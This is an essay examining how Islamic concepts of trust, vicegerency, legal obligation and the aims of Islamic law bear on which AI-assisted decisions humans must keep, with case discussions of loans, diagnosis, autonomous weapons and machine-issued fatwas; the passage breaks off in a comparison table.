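# Amanah and khilafah as grounds for human accountability in Islamic AI ethics

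## Trust, vicegerency and the aims of Islamic law

In Islamic AI ethics, Muslim jurists, theologians and engineers judge artificial intelligence by the scriptures and law of Islam. Many of them start from two Arabic words. *Amanah* means a trust, something that one party leaves in another's keeping and for which the keeper must answer. *Khilafah* means vicegerency or successorship, and a *khalifa* is someone who holds it. In this literature, *khilafah* and *khalifa* refer to the role of human beings on earth, although the same words are used for the political caliphate. Most of these writers also draw on the *maqasid al-shari'a*, the aims that jurists find behind the individual rules of Islamic law. *Revelation and Artificial Intelligence* (Ibrahim, 2026) uses all three concepts and concludes that AI is a human-made tool, not a moral agent, so people remain responsible for how they design,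 govern and use it.

That still leaves the practical question of which decisions a human must make, and why. A bank can let software refuse a loan, and a hospital can let it rank patients, without anyone looking at the individual case.

### The texts on trust and vicegerency

Muslims hold the Qur'an to be God's speech, revealed to Muhammad in the seventh century. The hadith, used alongside it, are reports of what Muhammad said and did. Writers on AI repeatedly cite four Qur'anic verses and one hadith.

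In Qur'an 33:72, God describes offering the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which were afraid of it and declined. Humankind accepted it, and God calls humankind unjust and ignorant. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator whom Muslims still read widely, relays in his *Tafsir* (commentary) an early report in which Adam asks what the trust involves before accepting it. God answers that good will be rewarded and evil punished. In another report, the heavens and mountains refused because they respected God's religion and feared failing in its duties, not out of disobedience. Scholars dispute what the trust was, but Ibn Kathir saw no contradiction among the early answers because he thought they all meant accepting commands and prohibitions and their consequences. The earlier commentator al-Tabari, quoted in IslamQA's *What is meant by the trust which Adam took upon himself*,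 preferred a reading that covers both religious trusts and trusts between people.

In its ordinary sense, amanah means a trust between people. Qur'an 4:58 uses it this way when God commands people to return trusts to their owners and to judge justly between others. Ibn Kathir's comment on the verse, *The Command to Return the Trusts to Whomever They Are Due*, includes the usual story of its origin. On the day Muhammad took Mecca, he borrowed the key of the Kaaba, the city's central shrine, from its keeper, Uthman ibn Talha. He came out reciting this verse and gave the key back. Ibn Kathir nevertheless applies the command to everyone. It covers what people owe God, such as prayer, fasting and vows, and what they owe each other, including deposits that nobody wrote down. God will exact at the Resurrection whatever a person fails to return in this life. Ibn Kathir cites a hadith in which even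 a hornless sheep gets its due from the horned one.

The word *khalifa* comes from Qur'an 2:30, where God tells the angels that he is going to place a khalifa on earth. They ask whether he will put there someone who spreads corruption and sheds blood, when they already praise him. He replies that he knows what they do not. In *Adam and His Children inhabited the Earth, Generation after Generation*, his comment on this verse, Ibn Kathir takes the angels to be asking for the reason, not objecting. He expands God's reply to say that the benefit of creating such a being outweighs the harm the angels foresee. Translators disagree about what khalifa means, and the English versions on Quran.is include "vicegerent", "successive human authority" and "generations after generations". The choice determines whether the verse gives human beings an office at all, a dispute that a later section takes up.

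The word khalifa more clearly carries authority in Qur'an 38:26. God tells David that he has made him a khalifa in the land, orders him to judge between people with truth, and warns him against following his own desires. He says that those who stray and forget the Day of Reckoning will be severely punished. Ibn Kathir, in *Advice to Rulers and Leaders*, treats the verse as counsel to everyone in power. He recounts that the caliph al-Walid ibn Abd al-Malik once asked a learned man whether anyone could call the caliph to account. After requesting safe conduct, the man asked whether al-Walid was dearer to God than David, whom God made both prophet and ruler and still warned. A modern commentary, the *Tazkirul Quran Tafsir*, extends the command to David to ordinary people, each within his or her own sphere of authority.

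The hadith makes the same extension. In the version compiled by Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj in the ninth century, which Hadith Unlocked gives in English, Muhammad tells his listeners that each of them is a shepherd and must answer for a flock. The ruler answers for the people, a man for his family, a woman for her husband's household and children, and a slave for his master's property. The slave neither owns the property nor chose the task, and he works under another person's orders, yet he still answers for what is in his care. The flocks also overlap, so one person's accountability does not release the others. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) applies the hadith to the developers and executives who build AI tools, calling them shepherds over a vast digital expanse.

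### Who answers, and before whom

Only some people can carry the responsibility that Ibn Kathir found in the trust. Jurists call being under God's commands *taklif*, and a person in that state a *mukallaf*. *Taklif* suggests burdening someone. Al-Baqillani, a jurist and theologian who died in 1013, defined it as imposing on God's servant something the servant finds hard.

*The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif* (Alaghbri, 2020) works out who qualifies for taklif from the writings of al-Baqillani and four later jurists. All five belonged to the Ash'ari school, one of the main schools of Sunni theology, and other schools differ on some of the details. They understood taklif as a kind of speech that God addresses to a person in order to be understood. The person must therefore be able to understand it, and the jurists broke this ability down into maturity, reason and comprehension.

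Puberty is the sign of maturity. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Amidi explained that reason develops in a child gradually and out of sight, so God chose a sign that anyone can observe. Here the jurists used "reason" to mean the ability to tell what is real from what is not and benefit from harm. Comprehension also requires the mukallaf, the person under obligation, to understand that the words are a command or a prohibition, that reward and punishment follow, that God is the one commanding, and what he commands. Al-Ghazali argued that this is necessary because taklif, the imposing of obligation, requires obedience, nobody can obey without intending to, and nobody can intend what he does not know. Al-Amidi concluded that addressing such commands to a being without reason and comprehension is as impossible as addressing them to an animal or an inanimate object.

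Accountability here depends far more on a person's state of mind than on power over events. Al-Baqillani held that a man whom others force to divorce his wife remains a mukallaf, since he knows what he is doing and intends it. A well-known hadith, *Sunan Abi Dawud 4398*, names three people whose deeds go unrecorded: the sleeper until he wakes, the insane person until reason returns, and the boy until puberty.

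Kamali notes in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, a standard English textbook, that a mukallaf must understand a command well enough to act on it but need not believe in it, so non-Muslims can qualify. The schools disagree about someone who lives in isolation and never hears of revelation. The Ash'aris hold that such a person is not a mukallaf, because obligation begins with God's communication. The Mu'tazila, an early rationalist school, thought that human reason could discover right and wrong unaided, and they held this person responsible.

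The law still covers children and the insane in some respects. Jurists distinguish taklif from *ahliyyah*, or legal capacity. Mahmood's *The Legally Accountable Person* divides ahliyyah into a capacity to hold rights, which every human being has from birth, and a capacity to act, which comes later. An infant can therefore inherit a house but not sell it.

A person can be answerable to God without being answerable to a court, and the reverse. Kamali points out that a duty remains a duty even when God states no punishment for neglecting it, and that the punishment may wait until the hereafter. In his examples, a worldly claim arises when the amount owed is fixed, so someone who leaves a debt or the annual alms tax unpaid still owes it. Feeding the hungry is also a duty, but neglecting it leaves no debt because nobody has fixed how much a person should give.

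Islamic law also recognizes liability without sin. Al-Zarkashi, a fourteenth-century jurist whom Alaghbri cites, discussed the case of a child or an animal that destroys someone's property. Neither is a mukallaf, so neither has sinned, but the child's custodian or the animal's owner must compensate for the loss. Jurists call this liability *daman*. To account for such cases, they distinguish God's commands, which apply only to the mukallaf, from declaratory rules, which attach a consequence to an event regardless of who or what causes it.

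AbuTaleb and colleagues rely on the same separation when they criticise Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. They argue that a company can be guilty before God even if it is not liable in court. They want developers of generative AI to face both kinds of accountability, as doctors did in the Islamic tradition, where a practitioner was liable for harm he could have foreseen.

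### The aims of the law and the weighing of benefit

According to the verses on trust, people will answer for their decisions. No scripture deals with diagnostic programs, so the verses do not specify what a good decision about one would be. For new cases like this, jurists turn to the purposes of existing rules.

The five classical purposes of Islamic law are the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists draw these purposes from known rules. The ban on murder protects life, the ban on wine protects the intellect, the ban on adultery protects lineage and the ban on theft protects property, while duties such as prayer sustain religion. A jurist can then apply the purposes to a case that no rule mentions. AbuTaleb and colleagues would assess a medical AI system by how well it protects life, and AI-generated lessons by how they affect pupils' intellects. Many modern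 writers add further purposes, often human dignity.

*Maslahah* is a benefit that serves these aims, and *mafsadah* is a harm to them. English authors often translate maslahah as "public benefit", which captures its social side but can mislead. Maslahah includes consequences for the next life as well as this one, and it is not the same as what people want or a sum of money. The model for weighing benefit against harm comes from Qur'an 2:219, where God grants that people get some benefit from wine and gambling but declares the sin in them greater. A legal maxim likewise puts preventing harm before securing benefit. The classical schools disagreed about how far a jurist may rely on benefit alone where no text supports him.

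Benefits also differ in urgency, and jurists sort them into three ranks.

- *Necessities* are the things without which life or society breaks down. Food is one, and so a starving person may eat the meat of an animal found dead, which Muslims may not otherwise touch.
- *Needs* are the things without which people get by, but with real hardship. A traveller may put off the Ramadan fast for this reason.
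- *Enhancements* make life more decent and pleasant. Worshippers avoid raw onion and garlic before they join others in prayer.

Kamali reports all three rules, though in discussing concessions and disliked acts. The ranks matter when interests conflict, because a necessity can justify what a mere need cannot, as Kamali's account of forbidden acts shows. God forbids some acts for their own sake, and only a dire threat to one of the five protected values can excuse them. For example, a person may drink wine to save a life. Other acts are forbidden because of what surrounds them or what they lead to, and relieving hardship is enough to excuse these. A doctor may therefore examine a patient's private parts even when the illness is not dangerous.

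This weighing comes after a presumption of permissibility. Kamali explains that jurists treat something as permissible where the law has no ruling on it, and that they base this on Qur'an 2:29, where God says that he created everything on earth for humankind. A new kind of software is therefore lawful by default, and anyone who wants to forbid a use of it, or to insist that a person make the decision instead, has to give grounds.

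### Fatwas, resolutions and articles

No single office settles such questions for all Muslims. In Kamali's account, all law comes from God, and people learn it directly from revelation or indirectly through inference and *ijtihad*, a qualified jurist's own reasoning to a ruling that the texts do not state outright. Even a ruler's command binds people only because God told them to obey it. A jurist's opinion on AI is therefore an attempt to find God's ruling, and it may be wrong.

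The attempts come in several forms, which carry different weight. A *fatwa* is a qualified jurist's answer to a question of religious law. In Sunni practice, someone who asks for a fatwa may go on to ask another jurist, whereas a judge's verdict binds the parties to a case. Among Twelver Shi'is, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, lay believers commit themselves to following a senior jurist, so that jurist's fatwas bind them more strongly.

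An academy's resolution is the joint work of many jurists. The best-known academy, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. Its members hear research papers, debate them and adopt a common text. Because jurists from different countries and schools of law have agreed on it, the resolution has more standing than one scholar's fatwa. But courts and regulators have to follow it only where a state has written it into its own law.

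An academic article has only the authority of its arguments. Peer reviewers may vouch for its scholarship, but they cannot make it a ruling, and its author need not be a jurist. Ibrahim's study, for example, is a thematic reading of Qur'anic verses, commentaries and recent scholarship, and does not examine actual AI systems. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that they offer general principles and leave definitive rulings to further ijtihad, and they warn non-specialists against drawing conclusions on their own from the paper's method of weighing benefits and harms. Much of the writing on trust, vicegerency and machines consists of similar articles. When a scholar argues in one of them that a machine may not decide some matter, Muslims are not yet obliged to observe that prohibition.

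## The argument that humans cannot hand their trust to machines

Writers who start from the trust in Qur'an 33:72 often conclude that people may use machines but may not let machines take over what God asked of humankind. They seldom spell out every step between the verse and the conclusion. Put together from several authors, the argument runs like this:

1. God gave the trust to human beings. Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, take this from 33:72 and infer that people hold power as trustees, not as owners. Razzaq and Razzaq (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, add two verses on vicegerency, 2:30 and 6:165.
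2. Bearing the trust takes someone who can form an intention, understand an act and answer for it. Ibrahim names reason, free will and intention as the basis of accountability, and cites Qur'an 99:7–8 on God's reckoning of every deed, however small. Rehman and Khalid cite a hadith that actions count only by their intentions. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, say that morally significant acts must come from deliberate choice, and appeal to the Qur'an and hadith without naming a passage.
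3. AI has none of these capacities. Ibrahim writes that it can imitate decision-making but has no moral awareness and no purpose of its own. Kannike and Fahm say that it lacks human intentionality. This is a claim about machines, and neither supports it from scripture.
4. AI therefore cannot bear the trust. Ibrahim puts this in legal terms: *taklif*, or obligation to God, cannot pass to a machine. For Rehman and Khalid, AI can extend what people are able to do but cannot inherit their answerability.
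5. Humans must therefore keep authority over consequential decisions. Rehman and Khalid would let AI assist with such decisions but never become their "final driver". Razzaq and Razzaq require human deliberation in health care, criminal justice and employment. Neither pair cites a text that says this directly.

The first two steps have good support. A later section examines doubts about whether the Qur'an makes humans God's vicegerents, but those doubts do not affect 33:72. The Ash'ari account of taklif gives the second step a firmer basis than these papers do.

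The claim that AI lacks the necessary capacities needs more support. The jurists defined reason partly as the ability to tell benefit from harm, and a program that separates dangerous drug combinations from safe ones goes some way towards doing this. Comprehension in their sense is much harder for a machine because it includes knowing that the commands come from God. The argument's final step is the weakest, since a person may be able to answer for a decision without having made it. A later section discusses this question.

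### Conscience, rank and good design

Rehman and Khalid, who work at a religious institute in Gujranwala, Pakistan, argue that good regulation is not enough. They support audits, documentation and legal oversight, but they think these can only restrain what people do and cannot make anyone sincere. Regulation leaves out *taqwa*, an awareness of God that leads people to restrain themselves. Their main example is the Ramadan fast, which God prescribes in Qur'an 2:183 so that believers may attain taqwa. Someone who is fasting could drink water in private without anyone knowing, so they keep the fast only because of their conscience.

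Rehman and Khalid want a human overseer with independent judgement who is willing to refuse a result that is efficient but wrong. An official who approves whatever the software recommends is present but has not taken responsibility. They acknowledge the objection that conscience is unreliable because people deceive themselves. They answer that taqwa is a trained conscience, corrected by revelation, worship and self-examination, and that outside rules remain necessary.

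The answer is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for Rehman and Khalid. God calls humankind unjust and ignorant in the same verse that describes the trust. If a machine may not decide because it has no conscience, an official who has never trained his own should not decide either. They recommend ethical training for developers and users but offer no way to tell whether it has worked.

Omar Hasan Kasule, a physician who chairs hospital ethics committees in Riyadh, starts instead from the rank of human beings in creation. In lecture notes for the World Congress of Bioethics in Qatar, Kasule (2025) lists five attributes through which God made humans superior to other creatures:

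- *istikhlaf*, or vicegerency, for which he cites Qur'an 2:30
- *haml al-amanah*, carrying the trust
- *taskhir*, having the rest of creation at one's service
- *isti'mar*, building up the earth and its civilizations
- *akhlaq*, morality

DigiBangla Tech's *AI and Ethics* (2025) reports a keynote in Dhaka in which Kasule argued that people have a duty to control technology because they created it through these five attributes. He placed AI under taskhir, as something for people to use, with no authority of its own. He worried that systems that learn and propose diagnoses are starting to reverse this relation, and said that humans can never surrender their moral agency or judgement to machines.

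According to the argument from rank, God appointed humans to be in charge, so even a machine that could understand and intend would have no right to take over. This argument protects Kasule's position against advances in AI better than the argument from intention does, but it relies more heavily on the disputed reading of Qur'an 2:30.

Kannike and Fahm, who teach in Nigeria, argue that someone who leaves a choice to an algorithm no longer makes it deliberately, and so weakens their own accountability before God. They also object that the patient, borrower or defendant may not have understood or agreed to the process. A hospital could meet this second objection by explaining an automated diagnosis and asking the patient's permission. Kannike and Fahm mention amanah itself only when discussing surveillance, where they argue that those in authority hold their power in trust and betray that trust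 by intruding on people's lives.

In *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan Melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam al-Quran*, a Malay-language study, Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues (2025) pair amanah with *ihsan*, which means doing something as well as one can, aware that God sees it. They collected thirteen Qur'anic passages on ihsan and six on amanah and sorted them into themes. They cite al-Qurtubi, a thirteenth-century commentator, for the view that the trust in Qur'an 33:72 includes reason, freedom to choose and the ability to create. They conclude that engineers and policymakers must protect users' data, avoid bias and make sure that automated decisions oppress nobody. On their view, selling personal data without permission would be the kind of betrayal of trust that God forbids in Qur'an 8:27.

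This argument still allows machines to make decisions. In their introduction, Abu Bakar and colleagues even want developers to program AI with moral principles and practical wisdom so that it can make ethical judgements and act responsibly. Ibrahim starts from the same verse but takes nearly the opposite view, that only humans can be moral agents.

### Deciding a case and overseeing a system

These authors all want people to remain responsible, but they ask for different things in practice.

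| Author | What they ask for | Must a person decide each case? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehman and Khalid | AI only as an assistant; reviewers with real power to refuse its output | Yes, if the decision is morally consequential |
| Razzaq and Razzaq | Human deliberation over lethal force; deliberation or oversight elsewhere | Yes for lethal force, otherwise unclear |
| Kasule | Human control, with no surrender of judgement | Apparently, but he gives no procedure |
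| Ibrahim | Human control, audits and continuous supervision | No |
| Kannike and Fahm | Oversight bodies, transparency and clearly assigned responsibility | No |
| Abu Bakar and colleagues | Responsible design and data protection | No |

A bank could satisfy Ibrahim by having staff supervise and regularly audit its lending software, even if nobody read the individual applications. Ibrahim would hold the bank responsible because it controls the technology and benefits from it. Rehman and Khalid would want a loan officer to make the decision, at least if they count a refused loan as morally consequential.

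They do not say how to tell. They list fields that need stricter supervision, including justice, policing, warfare, health care, education and religion, but people in a hospital make thousands of choices a day, many of them trivial. They also propose a "non-substitution rule", under which regulators would restrict, redesign or reject any application that in effect moves moral leadership from people to machines. Without a definition of moral leadership, a regulator could apply that rule to almost any application or to almost none. The aims of Islamic law, which the next section discusses, offer one way to make this distinction.

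Razzaq and Razzaq are less consistent. When they discuss human agency, they say that decisions in health care and criminal justice need "meaningful human deliberation", but in their recommendations they ask for "meaningful human oversight" of medical and judicial systems and object to delegating such decisions *entirely*. If software ranks the patients in an emergency department while a nurse watches the screen and can change the order, she is overseeing the ranking but may not have deliberated about any particular patient.

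Kannike and Fahm face the same problem with self-driving cars. When a crash is unavoidable, the car has to respond before anyone has time to think. They see that the car's lack of intention makes accountability difficult, but they want jurists, ethicists and engineers to set rules in advance rather than a ban. These rules should determine how the car minimizes harm and ensure it never favours people for their race or social status. People make the moral choice when they design the car, and the car then applies it to an accident that nobody foresaw.

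If that is deliberate enough for a decision about who gets hurt on a road, it is hard to see why it would never be enough in a bank or a clinic. A doctor has time to think and a car does not, but an argument based on that difference requires a human decision only where one is practical, which is a weaker claim than saying that the trust forbids delegation.

### Machines that choose whom to kill

Razzaq and Razzaq apply the argument most strictly to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. They start from the Islamic requirements that fighters distinguish combatants from civilians, keep force proportionate, and act with the right intention. They judge these weapons impermissible because choosing targets without human deliberation removes intention and accountability from the decision to kill.

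They add that current systems cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians or assess proportionality. This second reason is about performance and would weaken if the weapons improved, while the first would still apply to a weapon that never hit a civilian.

Muhammad and Rahmani reach a similar conclusion by comparing international humanitarian law with Islamic law. They argue that the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity all presuppose a human decision-maker who can judge the situation and answer for it morally. So does command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for what their forces do. Under Islamic law, they say, an autonomous weapon lacks *ahliyyah*, or legal capacity.

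The weapon's lack of legal capacity does not by itself support the objection. A rifle has no legal capacity either, and it needs none because the soldier who fires it does. The objection works only if the weapon makes a decision that the law reserves for a person. But Ibrahim and others in this literature insist that AI is merely an instrument. If they are right, the commander who launches the weapon is the one acting, and the intention is his.

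A stronger version of the argument would look at what the commander intends. A commander who picks out a target has judged that this particular person is a combatant, while one who releases a weapon to attack anyone matching a profile has made a general decision without judging the person who dies. The prohibition therefore depends on whether Islamic law requires a judgement about each target. Razzaq and Razzaq assume that it does, but do not support this with a juristic ruling.

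Another question is who is guilty when such a weapon kills wrongly. *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* (2026) finds that traditional Islamic jurisprudence has no precedent for non-human actors that simulate human agency without consciousness or accountability. That may well be true of criminal guilt, but the rules of *daman* on damage by animals and children offer at least a partial precedent for compensation. Compensating a dead civilian's family still does not establish who, if anyone, committed a crime.

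### Who stands behind a ruling

AbuTaleb and colleagues report an objection that human scholars are "programmed" too, by their teachers and their culture. If so, it is unclear why a jurist's training should qualify him to give a religious ruling when a language model's training does not.

They reject the materialist view of the mind behind this objection, but they also give a reply that does not depend on what minds are. A jurist forms an intention, can explain the reasoning behind a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. A model produces its output through an opaque statistical process, and no accountable author can explain the reasoning or answer for it. They conclude that ijtihad presupposes "accountable authorship".

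The argument from accountability is stronger than the argument that machines cannot think, because it still holds when a model reasons well. Even if a model produces careful reasoning and cites every source, it is not liable to anyone for the result.

But AbuTaleb and colleagues go too far in suggesting that nobody else can answer for it. When they discuss damage, they always hold a human responsible, whether the programmer, the company that deployed the system or the person who used it. They could correctly reply that paying for harm is different from defending a ruling, since a software company can compensate a misled believer without knowing any Islamic law.

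If a qualified jurist asks a model for a draft ruling, checks every source and inference, and signs it, the ruling has an author who intends it, can explain it and is liable for it. AbuTaleb and colleagues would still object, because they want all the analysis and conclusions to come from human scholars. But their own reply requires only that whoever signs can defend the reasoning. The risk of harm, rather than the lack of an author, may still justify the stricter rule, since a jurist who signs forty drafts a day will probably stop checking them.

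The reply also applies to fewer cases than the argument from trust. AbuTaleb and colleagues allow AI to pass on settled rulings, reasoning that even a child can read one out of a book. They require an accountable author for reasoning to a new ruling or applying a general one to a person's circumstances. A bank that refuses a loan does neither, because it makes no claim about God's law. The applicant may still deserve an explanation, but it takes a separate argument to show that a human must make the decision.

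### Values, rules and footnotes

Most of these papers move from a Qur'anic value to a recommendation in a sentence or two. Abu Bakar and colleagues, for example, cite Qur'an 2:283, a command to honour a trust, given in the context of debt, and infer that financial AI and blockchain systems need integrity. Few people would disagree, but the verse does not help a regulator decide whether a particular system may approve loans by itself.

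Collecting verses by keyword can also go wrong. Abu Bakar and colleagues cite Qur'an 4:62 as evidence that ihsan is a quality of believers who work for social harmony, but in that verse the word is part of an excuse by hypocrites, who swear that they meant only good. The thirteen passages that Abu Bakar and colleagues collect also leave out the well-known command in 17:23 to treat one's parents with ihsan. They concede that two values are not enough for a complete framework, and that others should test it on case studies.

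Ibrahim sorted verses and recent scholarship into three themes: knowledge and trust, human accountability, and the aims of the law. These themes show which subjects recur, but not which acts are forbidden. Ibrahim notes that amanah matches existing demands for transparency, explainability and accountability in AI, and argues that Islam gives those demands a deeper foundation in duty to God. That foundation does not change what the demands require, though it may well change how seriously a Muslim engineer takes them.

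Several citations fail to support the claims attached to them, sometimes at important points in the argument:

- Ibrahim credits the scholar Elmahjub with the claim that AI has no moral awareness and so is not an ethical agent, but the footnote leads to a paper by three other people.
- Rehman and Khalid support their account of moral authority with a study of how schoolteachers view generative AI. They also attribute the idea of humans as bearers of a trust to "Taha Hashas", which runs together the philosopher Taha Abderrahmane and Hashas, the author of an article about him.
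- Razzaq and Razzaq derive a requirement of clear evidence from Qur'an 2:245–252, most of which tells the story of Saul, David and Goliath.
- Kannike and Fahm cite a paper on AI bias against animals when they say that surveillance erodes freedoms which Islam protects.

The conclusions may still be true, and the classical account of taklif could support much of what these references do not. But the number of footnotes does not show that anyone has already proved the point.

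To derive a rule about decisions, a jurist would have to find a text or ruling that reserves a decision for a person, identify the reason, and show that it also applies to the new case. Razzaq and Razzaq come closest in their passage on weapons, where they start from established conditions on warfare and say which ones the machine violates. AbuTaleb and colleagues do something similar for fatwas by asking what ijtihad requires of the person who performs it. For decisions about loans or diagnoses, these authors offer only the general appeal to trust and responsibility.

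## The aims of the law as a test of which decisions humans must keep

If a hospital holds its patients' lives in trust, someone there must answer for every diagnosis, but this does not mean a doctor has to make each one. Jurists who reason from the aims of Islamic law can be more specific about which decisions humans must keep, because they ask what good a mistake would damage and how much that good matters. Raquib, Channa, Zubair and Qadir (2022) gave an early statement of this approach to AI.

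They sort a machine's benefits and risks into the three ranks of necessities, needs and enhancements. Diagnostic software works faster than a doctor, and they class this speed as an enhancement because it improves the work of saving lives but does not itself save them. A wrong diagnosis puts a patient's life at risk, and preserving life is a necessity. Since an enhancement cannot justify a threat to a necessity, they conclude that a hospital should not use AI just to diagnose more efficiently if it endangers lives more than a human doctor would.

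The ranks also help distinguish consequential decisions from trivial ones, a problem that Rehman and Khalid left open. An administrator can ask which of the five aims an error would harm, and how badly. A patient loses a morning to a scheduling error but may die if software misreads a scan, so the hospital has far more reason to put a doctor in charge of the scans, provided that the doctor reads them better than the software.

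### Blocking the means to harm

Raquib and colleagues also use *sadd al-dhara'i'*, or "blocking the means", by which a jurist forbids an otherwise lawful act because it is likely to lead to something unlawful. A classic example is Qur'an 6:108, where God tells believers not to insult other people's idols, in case the idolaters insult God in return. Jurists consider how likely the harm is. Al-Qarafi, who wrote in the thirteenth century, reported that scholars agree on forbidding people to dig wells in a public path and on letting farmers grow grapes, although somebody may turn them into wine. They disagree about many cases in between.

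Some American judges sentence people with the help of a recidivism score, a computer's estimate of how likely someone is to offend again. Raquib and colleagues would forbid this because a wrong score could lead to a wrong sentence and so damage a life. They cite research showing that one such program, COMPAS, rated many black defendants as a higher risk than lighter-skinned defendants with similar or worse records.

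This verdict is stricter than a rule that humans must decide, because the judge already decides with the score in view and Raquib and colleagues would take the score away. Judges also pass wrong sentences without a score, so to treat the score as a means to injustice, a jurist would have to show that it makes wrong sentences more likely. Raquib and colleagues make that kind of comparison for diagnosis but not for sentencing. They also write that a benefit to one person becomes prohibited if it has a probability of harming others, which, taken literally, would prohibit ambulances because they sometimes hit pedestrians.

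Their argument from bias is stronger. A score whose mistakes fall mostly on one group is unfair to that group even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. At a conference in Lahore in December 2021, which two of the four authors helped to convene, participants agreed that nobody should use AI to promote injustice in any form. A court could follow this principle by dropping a biased score, but that would not mean judges should always work without scores, because judges can be biased too.

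### Weighing in three kinds of conflict

AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organization, set out a fuller procedure. They call it *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the juristic method of weighing benefits and harms. It applies only where Islamic law leaves room for weighing. If an act is clearly forbidden, no expected benefit can make it permissible.

They distinguish three kinds of conflict:

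- *Benefit against benefit.* A Muslim school can afford either personalized teaching software or tools that help preserve Arabic. Jurists put what God requires before what he recommends, and a benefit to many people before a benefit to few.
- *Harm against harm.* A government can ban facial recognition and lose its help in finding missing children, or allow it and risk the kind of surveillance that China uses against Uyghurs. Jurists choose the lesser harm. The precedent is Muhammad's advice against rebuilding the Kaaba on its original foundations. Rebuilding was religiously preferable, but it might have shaken the faith of new converts.
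- *Benefit against harm in the same thing.* The algorithms that connect Muslims with scholars on social media also spread misinformation about Islam, and nobody can easily separate the two effects.

In their view, most uses of AI bring benefits and harms together like this. They apply the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefit. If a program would improve children's schoolwork but might expose them to harmful material, preventing the exposure takes priority, even if that means giving up the improvement.

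The maxim needs limits, because almost everything useful carries some risk. Ibn Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century jurist, allowed people to pursue a benefit that clearly outweighs its harm. On his reading, the maxim applies when the harm is greater than the benefit. When the two are equal, a jurist may choose between them or suspend judgement.

Scholars who do the weighing must also meet five conditions:

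1. *They know the aims and maxims of the law.* Otherwise they cannot rank the goods at stake.
2. *They check that an old category fits the new case.* Jurists call this *tahqiq al-manat*. A scholar who wants to treat an AI system as a mere tool has to consider how independently it acts, how predictable it is and whether it goes on learning.
3. *They understand the facts.* This means studying how AI systems work and what research has found about them.
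4. *They consider the consequences.* An AI tutor may help a pupil today and leave the pupil less able to think alone in ten years. Sadd al-dhara'i' belongs under this condition.
5. *They set priorities.* Harm to a whole community comes before harm to an individual, and certain harm before speculative benefit. AI is also less urgent where people have another way to get the same benefit.

AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that the list is modern, although each condition has classical roots.

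### The case of the machine-made fatwa

They work through one case in full, software that issues fatwas, and start with its benefits. The world has about 1.9 billion Muslims and too few qualified scholars, and many Muslims who live as minorities would in practice have no guidance without such software. Unlike a printed collection of fatwas, software can fit an answer to the questioner's school of law, location and level of knowledge. It can find precedents that a researcher would miss. It can also give everyone the same answer where scholars have reached consensus.

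They weigh this against several harms. In tests in early 2024, AI research tools for lawyers gave false information in 17% to 34% of cases. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that newer models rarely invent citations, but worry that a model will now cite a real precedent that does not fit the case, an error that an ordinary reader is less likely to notice. They also argue that a machine cannot perceive a questioner's spiritual state, or judge whether a strict or a lenient answer would do that person more good. Models trained mainly on English texts may skew their answers on Islamic law towards secular assumptions. Anyone can also get an official-sounding ruling from a chatbot that has no *ijaza*, the licence to teach or transmit that a scholar earns from a qualified teacher.

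They then consider each of the five conditions. They rank easier access to religious information as an enhancement under the aims of the law, because someone who waits for a fatwa usually suffers only inconvenience. False guidance threatens religion, which they call the paramount aim, so accuracy takes precedence over access.

When they check the category, they distinguish *naql*, passing on a ruling that scholars have already settled, from *ifta'*, issuing a ruling, and their verdict depends on this distinction. Suppose one person asks how many cycles of prayer are obligatory at dawn, and another asks whether her diabetes excuses her from this year's fast. The number of cycles is settled, so software may report it. Answering the woman with diabetes requires someone to apply a general rule to her condition, so the software should send her to a scholar.

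On the facts, they note that a developer can change a model overnight and introduce errors without users knowing. Among the consequences they fear are Muslims losing the habit of consulting living scholars and religious opinion drifting towards whatever view dominates online. They apply sadd al-dhara'i' (blocking the means to harm) because, even if developers could prevent major errors, permitting religious guidance from machines would open the way to these later harms. On priorities, they point out that scholars can use AI as an assistant, so the community does not have to choose between machine fatwas and no help from AI.

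The analysis ends in five guidelines:

- AI may transmit settled knowledge, but it may not issue fatwas by itself, reason to new rulings or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances.
- Qualified scholars may use it to search and organize texts, and must do the reasoning themselves.
- Teachers may use it to explain established rulings, with a prominent disclaimer, regular checks by scholars and referral of personal questions.
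- Muslim organizations should appoint committees of scholars and technical experts to assess each tool before use, monitor it and approve any changes.
- Providers must disclose a system's limits, its training data, how to report an error and which scholars are responsible for oversight.

These are more precise than anything that the writers on trust derive from Qur'an 33:72, and an organization could follow them. (Juristic academies have adopted their own positions on fatwas, which a later section covers.)

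The ranking of access is open to challenge. It suits a Muslim in Cairo who can ask a scholar tomorrow, but not people whose only alternative, as AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves report, is no guidance. Jurists define a need as something whose absence causes real hardship, and going without guidance can cause such hardship. The harm may be worse than hardship for a new convert who has to find out whether her marriage is still valid. The guidelines also forbid much of what made the software attractive, because answers fitted to one person's circumstances are usually ifta'.

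The appeal to sadd al-dhara'i' rests on a prediction about how Muslims will behave. AbuTaleb and colleagues note that the printing press, the internet and online fatwa banks also disrupted scholars' authority, but they do not propose to forbid any of those. They would therefore have to show that machine fatwas are more dangerous. One difference that supports their case is that a fatwa bank stores answers scholars wrote, while a chatbot composes new ones.

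### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Raquib and colleagues' verdict on diagnosis depends on the machine being riskier than the doctor. An example with invented figures shows how much this assumption matters. In it, 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease that doctors can treat if somebody finds it in time.

| Situation | Patients harmed if a doctor decides | Patients harmed if software decides | Safer choice |
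|---|---|---|---|
| The software is less accurate | 100 missed | 150 missed | Doctor |
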